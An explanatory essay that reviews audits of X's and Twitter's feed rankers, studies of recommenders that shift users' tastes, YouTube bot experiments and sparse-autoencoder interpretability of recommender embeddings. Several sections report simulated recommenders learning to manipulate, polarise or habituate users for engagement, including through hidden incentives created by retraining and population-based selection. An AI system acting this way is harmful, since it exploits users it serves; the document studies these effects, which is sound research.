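The chronological baseline is also limited to recent tweets from followed accounts. A ranked feed that also recommends strangers' tweets draws on a larger pool, so some of the difference may come from the pool and not from the ranker's scores. Users also tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so the baseline itself reflects earlier recommendations. If those recommendations had already made the chronological feed angrier, the audit would understate the total effect of ranking.

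The participants were younger than Twitter's US users in a 2020 national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, against 33%), and more of them were Democrats (56%, against 43%). When Milli and colleagues analyzed left-leaning and right-leaning users separately, the political effects held for both groups, except that left-leaning users felt no better about their own side. GPT-4, a language model, labeled the same tweets with similar results. This makes it less likely that participants' politics distorted the ratings, although GPT-4 saw only the text, not images or linked pages.

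Milli and colleagues counted only ten tweets, while Bouchaud and colleagues found that users viewed about 30 in an average session. But Milli and colleagues' results barely changed when they counted any number of tweets from the first five to the first ten.

### A feed built from what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a different feed for each participant. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets in a participant's pool a score of 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The new feed contained the ten tweets with the highest scores, with ties broken at random.

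The feed ranked by stated preference contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so the improvement alone is not enough to conclude that a platform should rank by stated preference.

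Suppose a left-wing reader's pool includes four tweets attacking the left and four attacking the right. If she says she wants to see only the attacks on the right, her new feed will have half as many hostile tweets but will be more one-sided. Consistent with this, participants' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different after the stated-preference feed than after the ranked feed.

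Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook's News Feed by users' stated preferences would reduce its favouritism towards people of the user's own race or religion. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preferences increased favouritism towards the user's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately. If so, asking users to slow down and think would not remove this kind of bias.

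Part of the drawback may come from the design. The pool contained only about twenty tweets, half of them selected by engagement, so it may have included few polite tweets from the other side. Because there were only three possible scores, many tweets must also have tied, which gives the tie-breaking rule a lot of influence. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile tweets became much less common and the reader's own side gained no extra prominence.

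### Nineteen values and 715 users

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their general values rather than about single tweets. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, to complete a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and preserving nature. A browser extension collected each participant's ranked For You feed and their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow.

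The researchers trained a language model on people's judgements and used it to label the values each post expressed. They then looked only at posts from followed accounts and estimated whether expressing a value made a post more or less likely to appear in For You. Excluding strangers' posts avoids one problem with simply comparing two feeds.

Posts about tradition, following rules and the safety of society gained the most, while posts about protecting nature, being dependable, caring for others and concern for all people were disadvantaged.

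To compare these gains with a person's own values, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n values, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. An invented case with five values shows the calculation.

| Value | User's ranking | Ranking by gain in the feed | d² |
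|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nature | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Independence | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tradition | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Rules | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. The feed in this case leans slightly away from the user's values, though it still boosts caring, the one they rank highest.

In the real data, people's own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values that ranking amplified. People had chosen accounts that tended to share their values, and the ranking then tended to pick out posts that matched those values less. The negative correlation is weak, and participants didn't notice it. When asked which values they thought the algorithm amplified, both Democrats and Republicans gave answers that slightly matched their own values.

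A user can disagree with a post that expresses a value they hold. For example, two people who both rank caring first can post furiously at each other about abortion, and each post may express care. The figures therefore don't measure how often users disagreed with what they saw. The Twitter audit measured that sort of discontent more directly, but with different users and in a different year.

### Likes, reposts and replies

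To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table shows the average correlation between participants' own values and the values associated with each action.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

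People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but the researchers point out that Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. If 1,000 actions included 68 replies and the rest were likes, replies would supply 68 × 27 = 1,836 points and likes 932, so about two thirds of the positive score would come from the action that matches people's values least. With the ten-to-one ratio of August 2026, the share would be about 42%.

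The table shows that people liked and reposted posts they agreed with more than posts they objected to, and these two actions made up more than nine in ten of those recorded. Press accounts often simplify this. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that people engage more with posts they object to. The mismatch comes from a rare action that is weighted heavily.

The evidence about replies is also limited. The 24 hours of tracking covered 31,536 views by 1,023 people, but the 961 likes, reposts and replies available for analysis came from only 149 of them. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, there were about 65, split between two parties. The difference between −0.070 and 0.056 could easily depend on a few very active users and on the values that a language model assigned to a few dozen posts. The correlations for the feeds are based on far more data.

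Users' behaviour is therefore a plausible reason for the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues describe this explanation as a theory that later work must test "causally and at high power". In an article for The Conversation, members of the team were less careful and called the weight on replies "the smoking gun".

### Why the gap was wider for Democrats

The average correlation between users' values and what the ranking amplified was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a popular article, the team claimed that the amplified content is more than four times more misaligned for Democrats, but such a ratio is unstable when one of the numbers is close to zero. The gap between the parties appeared again in the team's preregistered replication, where Democrats scored −0.199 and Republicans +0.037. The Republican feeds in that study leaned slightly towards their users' values, so there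 is no comparable ratio.

Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X see many posts that clash with their values and reply to argue, which leads the ranker to show them more such posts. They propose that this feedback loop is weaker for Republicans because they reply to posts closer to their own values. Epstein was more cautious in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), where he said that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that party identity might affect how people react.

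The misalignment for Democrats could also arise without a feedback loop. The researchers describe an amplification coefficient for each value, which suggests one set of coefficients for all users. If so, a ranking that promoted posts about tradition and rules equally for everyone would look misaligned for Democrats, who on average rank those values lower, even if no Democrat replied to any posts. The ranker trains on all users' engagement together, so it could learn this tilt from users as a whole. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform expressed values closer to those of Republican users.

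If a feedback loop exists, then among Democrats who start with similar feeds, those who argue most should see their feeds drift furthest from their values over the following weeks. Collecting feeds only once can't show whether this happens.

The team's preferred remedy is to rank by what people say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that participants configured in this way. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with their order in the engagement feed. This means that engagement ranking neither favors nor disfavors people's chosen values, whereas the 2026 study reports that it tends to disfavor them. Both could be right, because the 2025 study compares the order of posts, while the 2026 study measures which kinds of post the ranking promotes.

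Ranking by values has much the same drawback as the simulated Twitter feed. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed of only what matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he thinks many people would ask for some variety if a platform gave them time to think about it.

### X's boost for replies to friends

X gave no formal response, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, but Nikita Bier, until recently the company's head of product, said in a post on 18 August 2026 that the findings no longer held. He said X knew that angry replies were leading people to see more of the same content. The month before, he said, it had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which cut ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) by an order of magnitude.

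Bier's answer partly supports the theory, since he called the reply predictor "the largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait. Epstein and colleagues had inferred this from outside the company but had too few replies in their data to show it. However, Bier was defending a product, and his brief statement doesn't address the difference between the parties.

His reasons had also changed. Social Media Today reported that when he announced the change in July, he presented it as a small tweak to make friends' posts more visible, because their absence had left the replies "feeling more like a battleground with people you don't recognize".

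The change probably appears in X's published code, where JOPR finds that a reply normally has a weight of 5. X adds 15 when the user is replying to an original post by someone they follow who follows them back. The total of 20 is four times the normal weight, so Bier's "15x" may be a loose description of the added 15 points. Mick, reading a later release, also gives 20 points for a reply between people who follow each other.

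JOPR also reports that X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. The table applies these numbers to the calm post and the quarrel from the first example, assuming that X changed nothing else.

| Post | Score without the boost | Score with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post by a friend | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Quarrel started by a stranger | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quarrel started by a friend | 0.27 | 1.02 |

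The friend's calm post now ranks above the stranger's quarrel, so ragebait from strangers should become less common, as Bier claims. But the boost multiplies the predicted chance of a reply, so it helps a quarrel between friends far more than a friend's calm post. Whether feeds become more peaceful depends on how people behave with their friends, which can't be determined from the code. Friends may quarrel less, or may reply mostly to agree or joke.

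X still favours replies in general. In the August weights, a reply to a stranger's post counted ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times in 2023.

Bier's post, as 404 Media quotes it, doesn't define ragebait or give the figures behind the claimed reduction, and no outside researcher appears to have measured the change. Engadget's writer said his own feed suggested otherwise, but that is one person's impression. Repeating either audit with the same extension, the same baseline and new participants would be a fairly simple way to check properly. Without a new audit, the code shows only that a boost exists.

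### Many models behind one feed

Audits like these are good at measuring amplification, meaning how much more of something a feed shows than a named comparison feed. They can also show which users it affects most and how it changes over time. Researchers who repeat an audit after a company changes a weight can learn which part of the formula was responsible. If X changed only the reply weight and hostile posts became rarer, the old weight had been putting more of them in the feed.

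Working out from this how the ranker scores posts is much harder, because the auditor sees only the order of posts, which depends on several things at once. Under the 2023 weights, the quarrel scored 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.695. With the 2026 reply weight of 5, a model that predicted a 13.5% chance of a reply would give the same score, 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.135 × 5 = 0.695. From the feed alone, an auditor can't tell whether a post ranked high because the model predicted a high chance of a reply or because replies had a large weight.

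Now that X has published its weights, an auditor can separate the two more easily. But at best the auditor gets the predicted chance of a reply, and a model that tracks hostility could predict the same chance as a model that tracks which accounts a user argues with. The auditor can't tell which it is from the published code, because X hasn't published its training data, and the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that a model's behaviour depends much more on its training data than on its algorithm.

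Milli's participants marked tweets as hostile using a category that the researchers had chosen. The ranker may have learned something else that usually accompanies hostility, such as a large audience on both sides or a topic in the news that week, which would also put more hostile tweets in the feed. To tell whether the ranker responds to hostility itself, a researcher would have to test it on chosen posts or examine its embeddings, and an extension that reads finished feeds can do neither.

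## When the system changes the user it is predicting

When a ranker exploits a user's taste for quarrels, what it shows them may also make them react more to quarrels. This change can raise engagement. Whether training leads a ranker to cause it depends partly on how far into the future its objective extends.

### One reaction or a sum of reactions

A short-sighted ranker picks the post with the highest predicted reaction now. A planning ranker picks the post that leads to the highest total over many visits:

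total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reaction on the first visit, r₂ on the second, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reactions count, and at γ = 0 the ranker is short-sighted. Engineers usually train planning rankers by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time.

Suppose a calm post always gets a reaction of 0.5. A post showing a quarrel gets only 0.4 from a user who hasn't just seen one, but it makes the user more reactive, so a second one gets 0.8.

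| Posts shown | First visit | Second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, then calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quarrel, then quarrel | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The short-sighted ranker compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows the calm post. The user hasn't changed by the second visit, so it makes the same choice again, for a total of 1.0. A planning ranker that counts both visits equally shows quarrels both times, for a total of 1.2. If it discounts the second visit by a factor γ, it compares 0.4 + 0.8γ for quarrels with 0.5 + 0.5γ for calm posts, and it shows quarrels whenever γ is above one third. Nobody told either ranker to provoke anyone. The planning ranker can learn to do so just from data in which people who have just seen a quarrel react more to the next one.

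Short-sightedness protects only partially. If an election has already made the user reactive, a quarrel scores 0.8 on the next visit, so the short-sighted ranker shows it too, which keeps the user reactive for the following visit.

X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so its ranker appears to consider only the short term. Other companies have tried planning ahead. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites work at YouTube and Meta that significantly improved real-world performance.

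### How retraining and A/B tests can select for the same result

Rankers often show a few random posts to find out what people like. Suppose each visit has a 5% chance of including a random quarrel, and a user who sees one stays reactive. After 10 visits, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of users are reactive, and after 50 visits 92% are. Each time engineers retrain the ranker on the latest records, it identifies more people for whom quarrels score 0.8 and shows them quarrels. Nearly everyone ends up with the feed that a planning ranker would have chosen, although the model only predicts the next reaction. Real reactivity probably fades, which would slow this process or stop it.

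An A/B test can have a similar effect. A company gives two versions of a ranker to two random groups of users and keeps the version with more engagement. Suppose version A favours calm posts and version B, by accident of training, favours quarrels. After one visit, A leads in total engagement by 0.5 to 0.4, but after two visits B leads by 1.2 to 1.0. Companies have good reason to run longer tests, since short ones favour tricks that raise engagement only briefly, but here the longer test selects the version that changes users.

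Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, used simulations to test whether an outer round of this kind of selection could lead a learning system to act on a hidden incentive. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though it weren't there.

In one of their tests, a program chooses in each round to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a program that cooperated in the previous round gets an extra 1 in this one. Steady cooperation earns 0 per round and steady defection earns −0.5. Cooperating resembles showing the quarrel, because it lowers the reward now and raises it later. A program trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did.

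The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of the program at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The reward stayed the same, but the programs now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying. Programs that happened to cooperate had better scores at each copying step, so their parameters spread.

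They also found that cooperation can arise without outer selection. They trained programs with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, and set γ to 0 so that future rewards would not count. In three of five runs, the programs still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A program that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so the value it estimates for the current choice includes a reward produced by the previous one.

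The same confusion could affect a ranker that can't see what a user has just read. If four out of five quarrels in its records went to people who had just seen another quarrel, the average reaction to a quarrel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. That is higher than the calm post's 0.5, so the ranker shows quarrels to everyone, including newcomers who would have preferred the calm post.

### Changing minds or changing the audience

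Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a user an article always raised that user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

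The researchers stress that they built the effect of articles on users into the simulation. They found that selection among models increases this effect.

A recommender could improve its accuracy by changing people's interests or by losing the people who were hard to predict. On a real platform, these two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose 50 users react to half the posts they see and another 50 react to a tenth, for an average of 30%. If 25 of the less reactive users leave, the average rises to 37%, although nobody's behavior has changed. An outsider who saw only the average might conclude that the feed had made people more reactive.

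Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each model between copies of the environment so that it can't benefit later from its own actions. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. The invented quarrel example suggests one possible reason. If users move at random between versions A and B, half of B's quarrels reach people who have just seen a quarrel, and B averages (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. A still averages 0.5, because it shows only calm posts and gains nothing extra from reactive users. Swapping would help only if A benefited from those users too.

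The comparison with company A/B tests is my own extension of this research. The simulations copied model parameters automatically at short intervals, while a company's staff usually choose among a few versions over weeks, which may weaken the selection. But a test on millions of users can detect differences far too small to show up among 20 simulated models.

### A recommender that polarises its users

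Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating people's opinions through its suggestions to gain engagement later. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. The opinions never appear in the system's data. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but an article on national politics will probably interest only Alice.

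To test whether a system would do this, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. They took this rule, in simplified form, from research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

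The recommender was trained with Q-learning on five kinds of user. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the rule didn't affect, got centrist articles. The pattern also appeared with kinds of user absent from training.

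Showing a strong left user 30 left-wing articles would produce 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it took eight right-wing articles to bring the user to the 75% limit, the average total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. Even if it took 16 right-wing articles, the average would be 12.1 clicks, slightly more than from showing only left-wing articles.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed strength of the polarising effect. The manipulative strategy also had only a small advantage. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy although a mostly harmless one was about as good. The small advantage is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that gave up the manipulative strategy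 would lose little.

### Judging a feed by the user's earlier tastes

Engagement doesn't measure this kind of harm, because a user whose tastes the system has completely changed still counts as a success if they keep clicking. Carroll and colleagues propose also scoring the same feed by the preferences the user had at the start and by those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call the preference shifts that happen under random recommendations "natural."

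The test used simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The table gives the average total per session, and higher numbers mean more engagement or a better match.

| Recommender | Engagement | Match with starting tastes | Match with "natural" tastes |
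|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from posts that had no value to users judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users' tastes in the same direction, but less. For the last two rows, the researchers added both match scores to the training objective, which penalises a recommender for moving users away from their initial tastes.

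Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but it reduced the planning recommender's engagement by 30%. A company that used an A/B test to choose between the versions with and without the penalty would reject the penalised one.

The researchers also wanted companies to be able to predict such shifts before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer each user's changing preferences from their choices, then used it to simulate how users would respond to a new system. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overrated the worst one, estimating the planning recommender's match with users' starting tastes at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

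The random feed is a strange standard for what is natural, and the researchers present it only as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some people welcome a change in their tastes. A system that penalised every such change would give worse service to someone who wants to learn to enjoy jazz. On this view, a system would need to know which tastes people want to have.

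Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledged that not every real setting is like that. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured".

### More clicks on less-liked items

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compared a range of existing algorithms, also on simulated users. Each user scored every item before any recommender could influence them. The researchers then let the algorithms train and make recommendations, and checked how many of the clicks went to items the user had originally favoured.

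Suppose one algorithm gets 10 clicks from a user, 8 of them on favourites, and another gets 14 clicks, 7 of them on favourites. By their standard the second algorithm is more manipulative, because it gets more clicks but a smaller share of them are on favourites (50% rather than 80%). Across four simulated settings, two of which used models of user behaviour built from data, better scores on the usual measures were associated with more manipulation.

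Algorithms that arranged a whole list at once got extra clicks by exploiting comparison, since people tend to choose an item after seeing a similar but worse one beside it. This uses a bias without strengthening it or otherwise changing the user. The researchers measured lasting change separately, as a shift in the scores users gave to individual items, and found larger shifts with algorithms that took account of recent behaviour.

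They also found that algorithms trained on the records of a more manipulative system generally became more manipulative themselves. Of these studies' findings, this one most directly supports the worry about retraining, because the algorithms picked up the tendency from the records alone.

A falling share of favourites could also mean that users were discovering things they hadn't known they would like. The abstract of the published version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), is a little more careful than the first version's, concluding that a high click rate does not "necessarily" mean a better understanding of what users initially preferred.

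### Habits without planning

A feed might also strengthen the habit of opening the app while leaving people's tastes as they were. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated this with users who combine habit and planning:

value of an action = β × (value by planning) + (1 − β) × (value by habit)

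Suppose opening the app has a planning value of −1, because the user expects to regret it, and a habit value of +2, because it has often been fun. If staying away is worth 0, the user opens the app whenever β, the weight on planning, is below two thirds. Each enjoyable visit can raise the habit value, so someone who used to stay away may start opening the app even though they still expect to regret it.

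The recommender in this simulation keeps a running average of which recommendations users accept, and it doesn't plan. When it was built only for engagement, most simulated users who found most of the content addictive ended up overusing the app, while those who saw mostly non-addictive content gradually left. The outcome therefore depended on the user, as it would for people whose traits make it harder to stop.

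Livella and colleagues then paired the engagement module with another that was rewarded when users avoided content and penalized when they stayed too long. This reduced overuse, but many users eventually left. Updating both modules after every interaction gave a steadier balance. The users and data were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that overuse persisted under difficult conditions.

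### YouTube bots that copied real people

Other evidence suggests, contrary to these simulations, that people bring their tastes with them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied the live platform in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the browsing records of 87,988 US desktop users from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched centrist channels and 93 from people who watched far-right ones.

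For each history, four bots with YouTube accounts watched the same 60 videos, so the recommender had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one followed the top "up next" recommendation, one followed a random recommendation from the sidebar and one followed a random recommendation from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

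For centrist viewers, the four bots watched similar, mostly non-partisan videos. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers had, and the gap was widest for the most partisan people. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. If the recommender had been pushing people towards the extremes, the bots that followed it should have watched more partisan videos than the real viewers did.

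Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite positive regression estimates of 0.016 to 0.047, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, as confirmation that recommendations moderate viewing. These estimates are weaker support than they suggest, because they are the predicted gap for someone who had watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos beforehand, and hardly anyone in the sample fits that description. The direct comparison between bots is better evidence.

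In another experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. After about 30 of the centrist's videos, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar and the homepage had become neutral on average, but a few far-right videos kept appearing on the homepage until the end, 90 videos after the switch. After a longer far-right history of 120 videos, the homepage adjusted more slowly, but the sidebar adjusted just as fast. Users who want to stop getting far-right recommendations can apparently largely do so by changing what they watch.

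The researchers conclude that popular accounts of algorithmic manipulation are overstated. That seems fair for exposure to political videos on YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. The study is less informative about whether the system changes people, because a bot has no tastes to change. The real person's history also came partly from years of earlier recommendations. If a feed had made someone reactive in 2018 and they now went looking for quarrels themselves, this method would count all of it as their own preference.

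Studies that follow real people give more direct evidence of whether recommendations change users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite two that tracked YouTube users over many months. On average, viewing of radical content did not rise, and it closely matched what the same people looked at elsewhere. Kalra's experiment in India also found that tastes were largely stable. These averages could hide a small group of people who did change, and steady political viewing does not rule out changes in habits or in a taste for quarrels.

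### How far the strong claim holds outside simulation

All five studies in which a recommender changed its users relied on simulated users, and in most of them the researchers had written the users' susceptibility into the program. The studies show that a system can find and exploit such a susceptibility without being told to, but they can't show how susceptible real people are.

Recent evidence from live platforms concerns how people's behaviour changes their feeds. Nikita Bier said in August 2026 that angry replies on X had been leading people to see more of the same, and Amnesty's 2025 test in France showed TikTok feeds narrowing around what an account watched. Neither shows that the feed then changed the person's tastes, let alone that training had favoured a ranker because it did so.

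*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. The study had to use a biased fraction of the data that feeds the recommender. Trends in that data could also come from changes in Amazon's customers or stock, so the study can't isolate the recommender's effect.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to a planning ranker or a short-sighted one for several months, then give both groups the same feed. In the two-step example, if the planning ranker had only become better at finding quarrels its users already liked, both groups would react to a new quarrel at the same rate of 0.4. If it had changed its users, they would react at a rate of 0.8. The researchers would also have to count the people who quit each group, because the groups could react differently just because different kinds of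 people had stayed.

Companies that run A/B tests already have most of what they need to measure whether a recommender changes its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains why outsiders seldom see such evidence. Platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people gaming them, and they have little reason to publish proof of manipulation. Even if a test clearly showed a change, people could still disagree about whether it was harmful. The paper suggests that a platform could settle part of that disagreement beforehand by asking users, for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and using their answers in its recommendations.

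## Finding learned features inside the model

An auditor who sees only finished feeds can't tell whether a ranker tracks hostility or something that usually goes with it. To find out, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model. Several groups have begun using sparse autoencoders to do this for recommenders. The method came from research on language models and breaks an embedding into a few components that people can try to name.

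### Why nobody can simply read the features

A property can depend on a combination of entries, as the rotated version of the quarrel example showed. In an embedding with hundreds of entries, nothing indicates which combinations are meaningful.

Each entry also takes part in several properties at once. Suppose an embedding has two entries and the model would predict best by tracking three tastes. Training can give each taste its own direction, spaced evenly like the blades of a fan:

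- quarrels (1, 0)
- football (−0.5, 0.87)
- cookery (−0.5, −0.87)

Someone who likes only football gets the embedding (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with the football direction is 1, and with each of the others it is −0.5. If later steps treat negative numbers as zero, only football remains. For a user who likes both football and quarrels, both tastes are also recovered, though each appears at half strength. Researchers call this superposition, because the model stores more properties than the embedding has entries by letting their directions overlap.

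The drawback is that the first entry goes up for quarrels and down for football or cookery, so no single label fits it. A user who likes all three equally gets (0, 0), the same as a user who likes none. Superposition works only if most users have few of the tastes at once, and sparse autoencoders rely on the same condition.

### What platforms tell users

Users usually get a much simpler explanation, such as "because you liked" followed by an earlier item. Suppose a service names the past post that got the most weight. In the earlier attention example, an old football quarrel had 87% of the weight when the model scored a new one, so the line might read "because you liked a post about football". That would be true of the user's history, but it would leave out tone, which contributed 0.97 of the score of 1.70, while topic contributed only 0.73.

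European law requires somewhat more. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. Platforms must explain why they suggest certain information to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

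An honest list of ranking factors for a feed like X's might say that the order depends on which accounts a user follows, what they have liked and replied to, and how likely the model thinks they are to react to each post. It would not mention hostility, because a company can only list factors that someone there has already named. Every user also gets the same terms and conditions, but a learned feature may matter a lot for one user and hardly at all for another.

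The wording of Article 27 seems to allow such a list to include a learned feature. If a company discovered that a component tracking hostility decided much of its ranking, it would struggle to argue that this was not a significant criterion. But the article doesn't require companies to look for such components, and a company that never examines its model won't find any to list. Article 40 of the same law goes further for the largest platforms by letting regulators require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommenders. A regulator could ask what the learned components track, but the company would need a way to find out before it could answer.

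X has published its formula and weights as well as a list of parameters. In a March 2023 post quoted in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Elon Musk said that open source would let any interested person work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The formula and weights help with that, but they can't show what the ranker has learned.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the embedding u into a list of activations, one for each component, and a decoder uses the activations to rebuild the embedding:

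activations = ReLU(W_enc · u + b)

rebuilt u = W_dec · activations

W_enc, W_dec and b are numbers that training sets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which is how most components come to be inactive for any one user. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the embedding, so the rebuilt embedding is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

loss = |rebuilt u − u|² + λ · (sum of the activations)

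The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term, the sparsity penalty, penalises using many components or large activations. Designers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the network could lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving its activations and doubling the length of its directions.

The penalty explains how an autoencoder can find a feature that runs across several entries. In the rotated version of the quarrel model, a user who reacts to quarrels on any topic has the embedding (0.5, −0.5). The decoder could rebuild this from two components, one for a positive first entry and one for a negative second entry, each with an activation of 0.5, for a total of 1. It could also use a single component pointing along (0.71, −0.71), which tracks a taste for quarrels, with an activation of 0.71. Both reconstructions are perfect,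 but training favours the single component because its penalty is lower. The penalty also makes the rebuilt embedding a little too short. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the activation is about 0.61 instead of 0.71.

Training produces components without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the users or items that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. Researchers may also give the model some examples that don't activate the component, to help it identify what distinguishes the ones that do.

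A component's name describes what the component correlates with, but doesn't show whether the recommender uses it. To test that, researchers change the component's activation, rebuild the embedding, give it to the recommender and compare the new recommendations with the old ones. They should also change some randomly chosen components by the same amount for comparison, since almost any change will alter a ranking a little.

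### Seventy-five known habits

It is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right features in real data, because nobody knows what they are. In the Amazon paper *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) addressed this by inventing shoppers whose habits they knew.

Their theory starts with the case where a shopper's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything they bought. If 70% of the shopper's orders come from being a dog lover and 30% from being a new parent, their embedding should be close to 0.7 times the typical "dog lover" embedding plus 0.3 times the typical "new parent" one. The shopper's embedding is then a weighted sum of a few directions, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. For a transformer the argument is only approximate, because attention makes each purchase's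 representation depend on the others.

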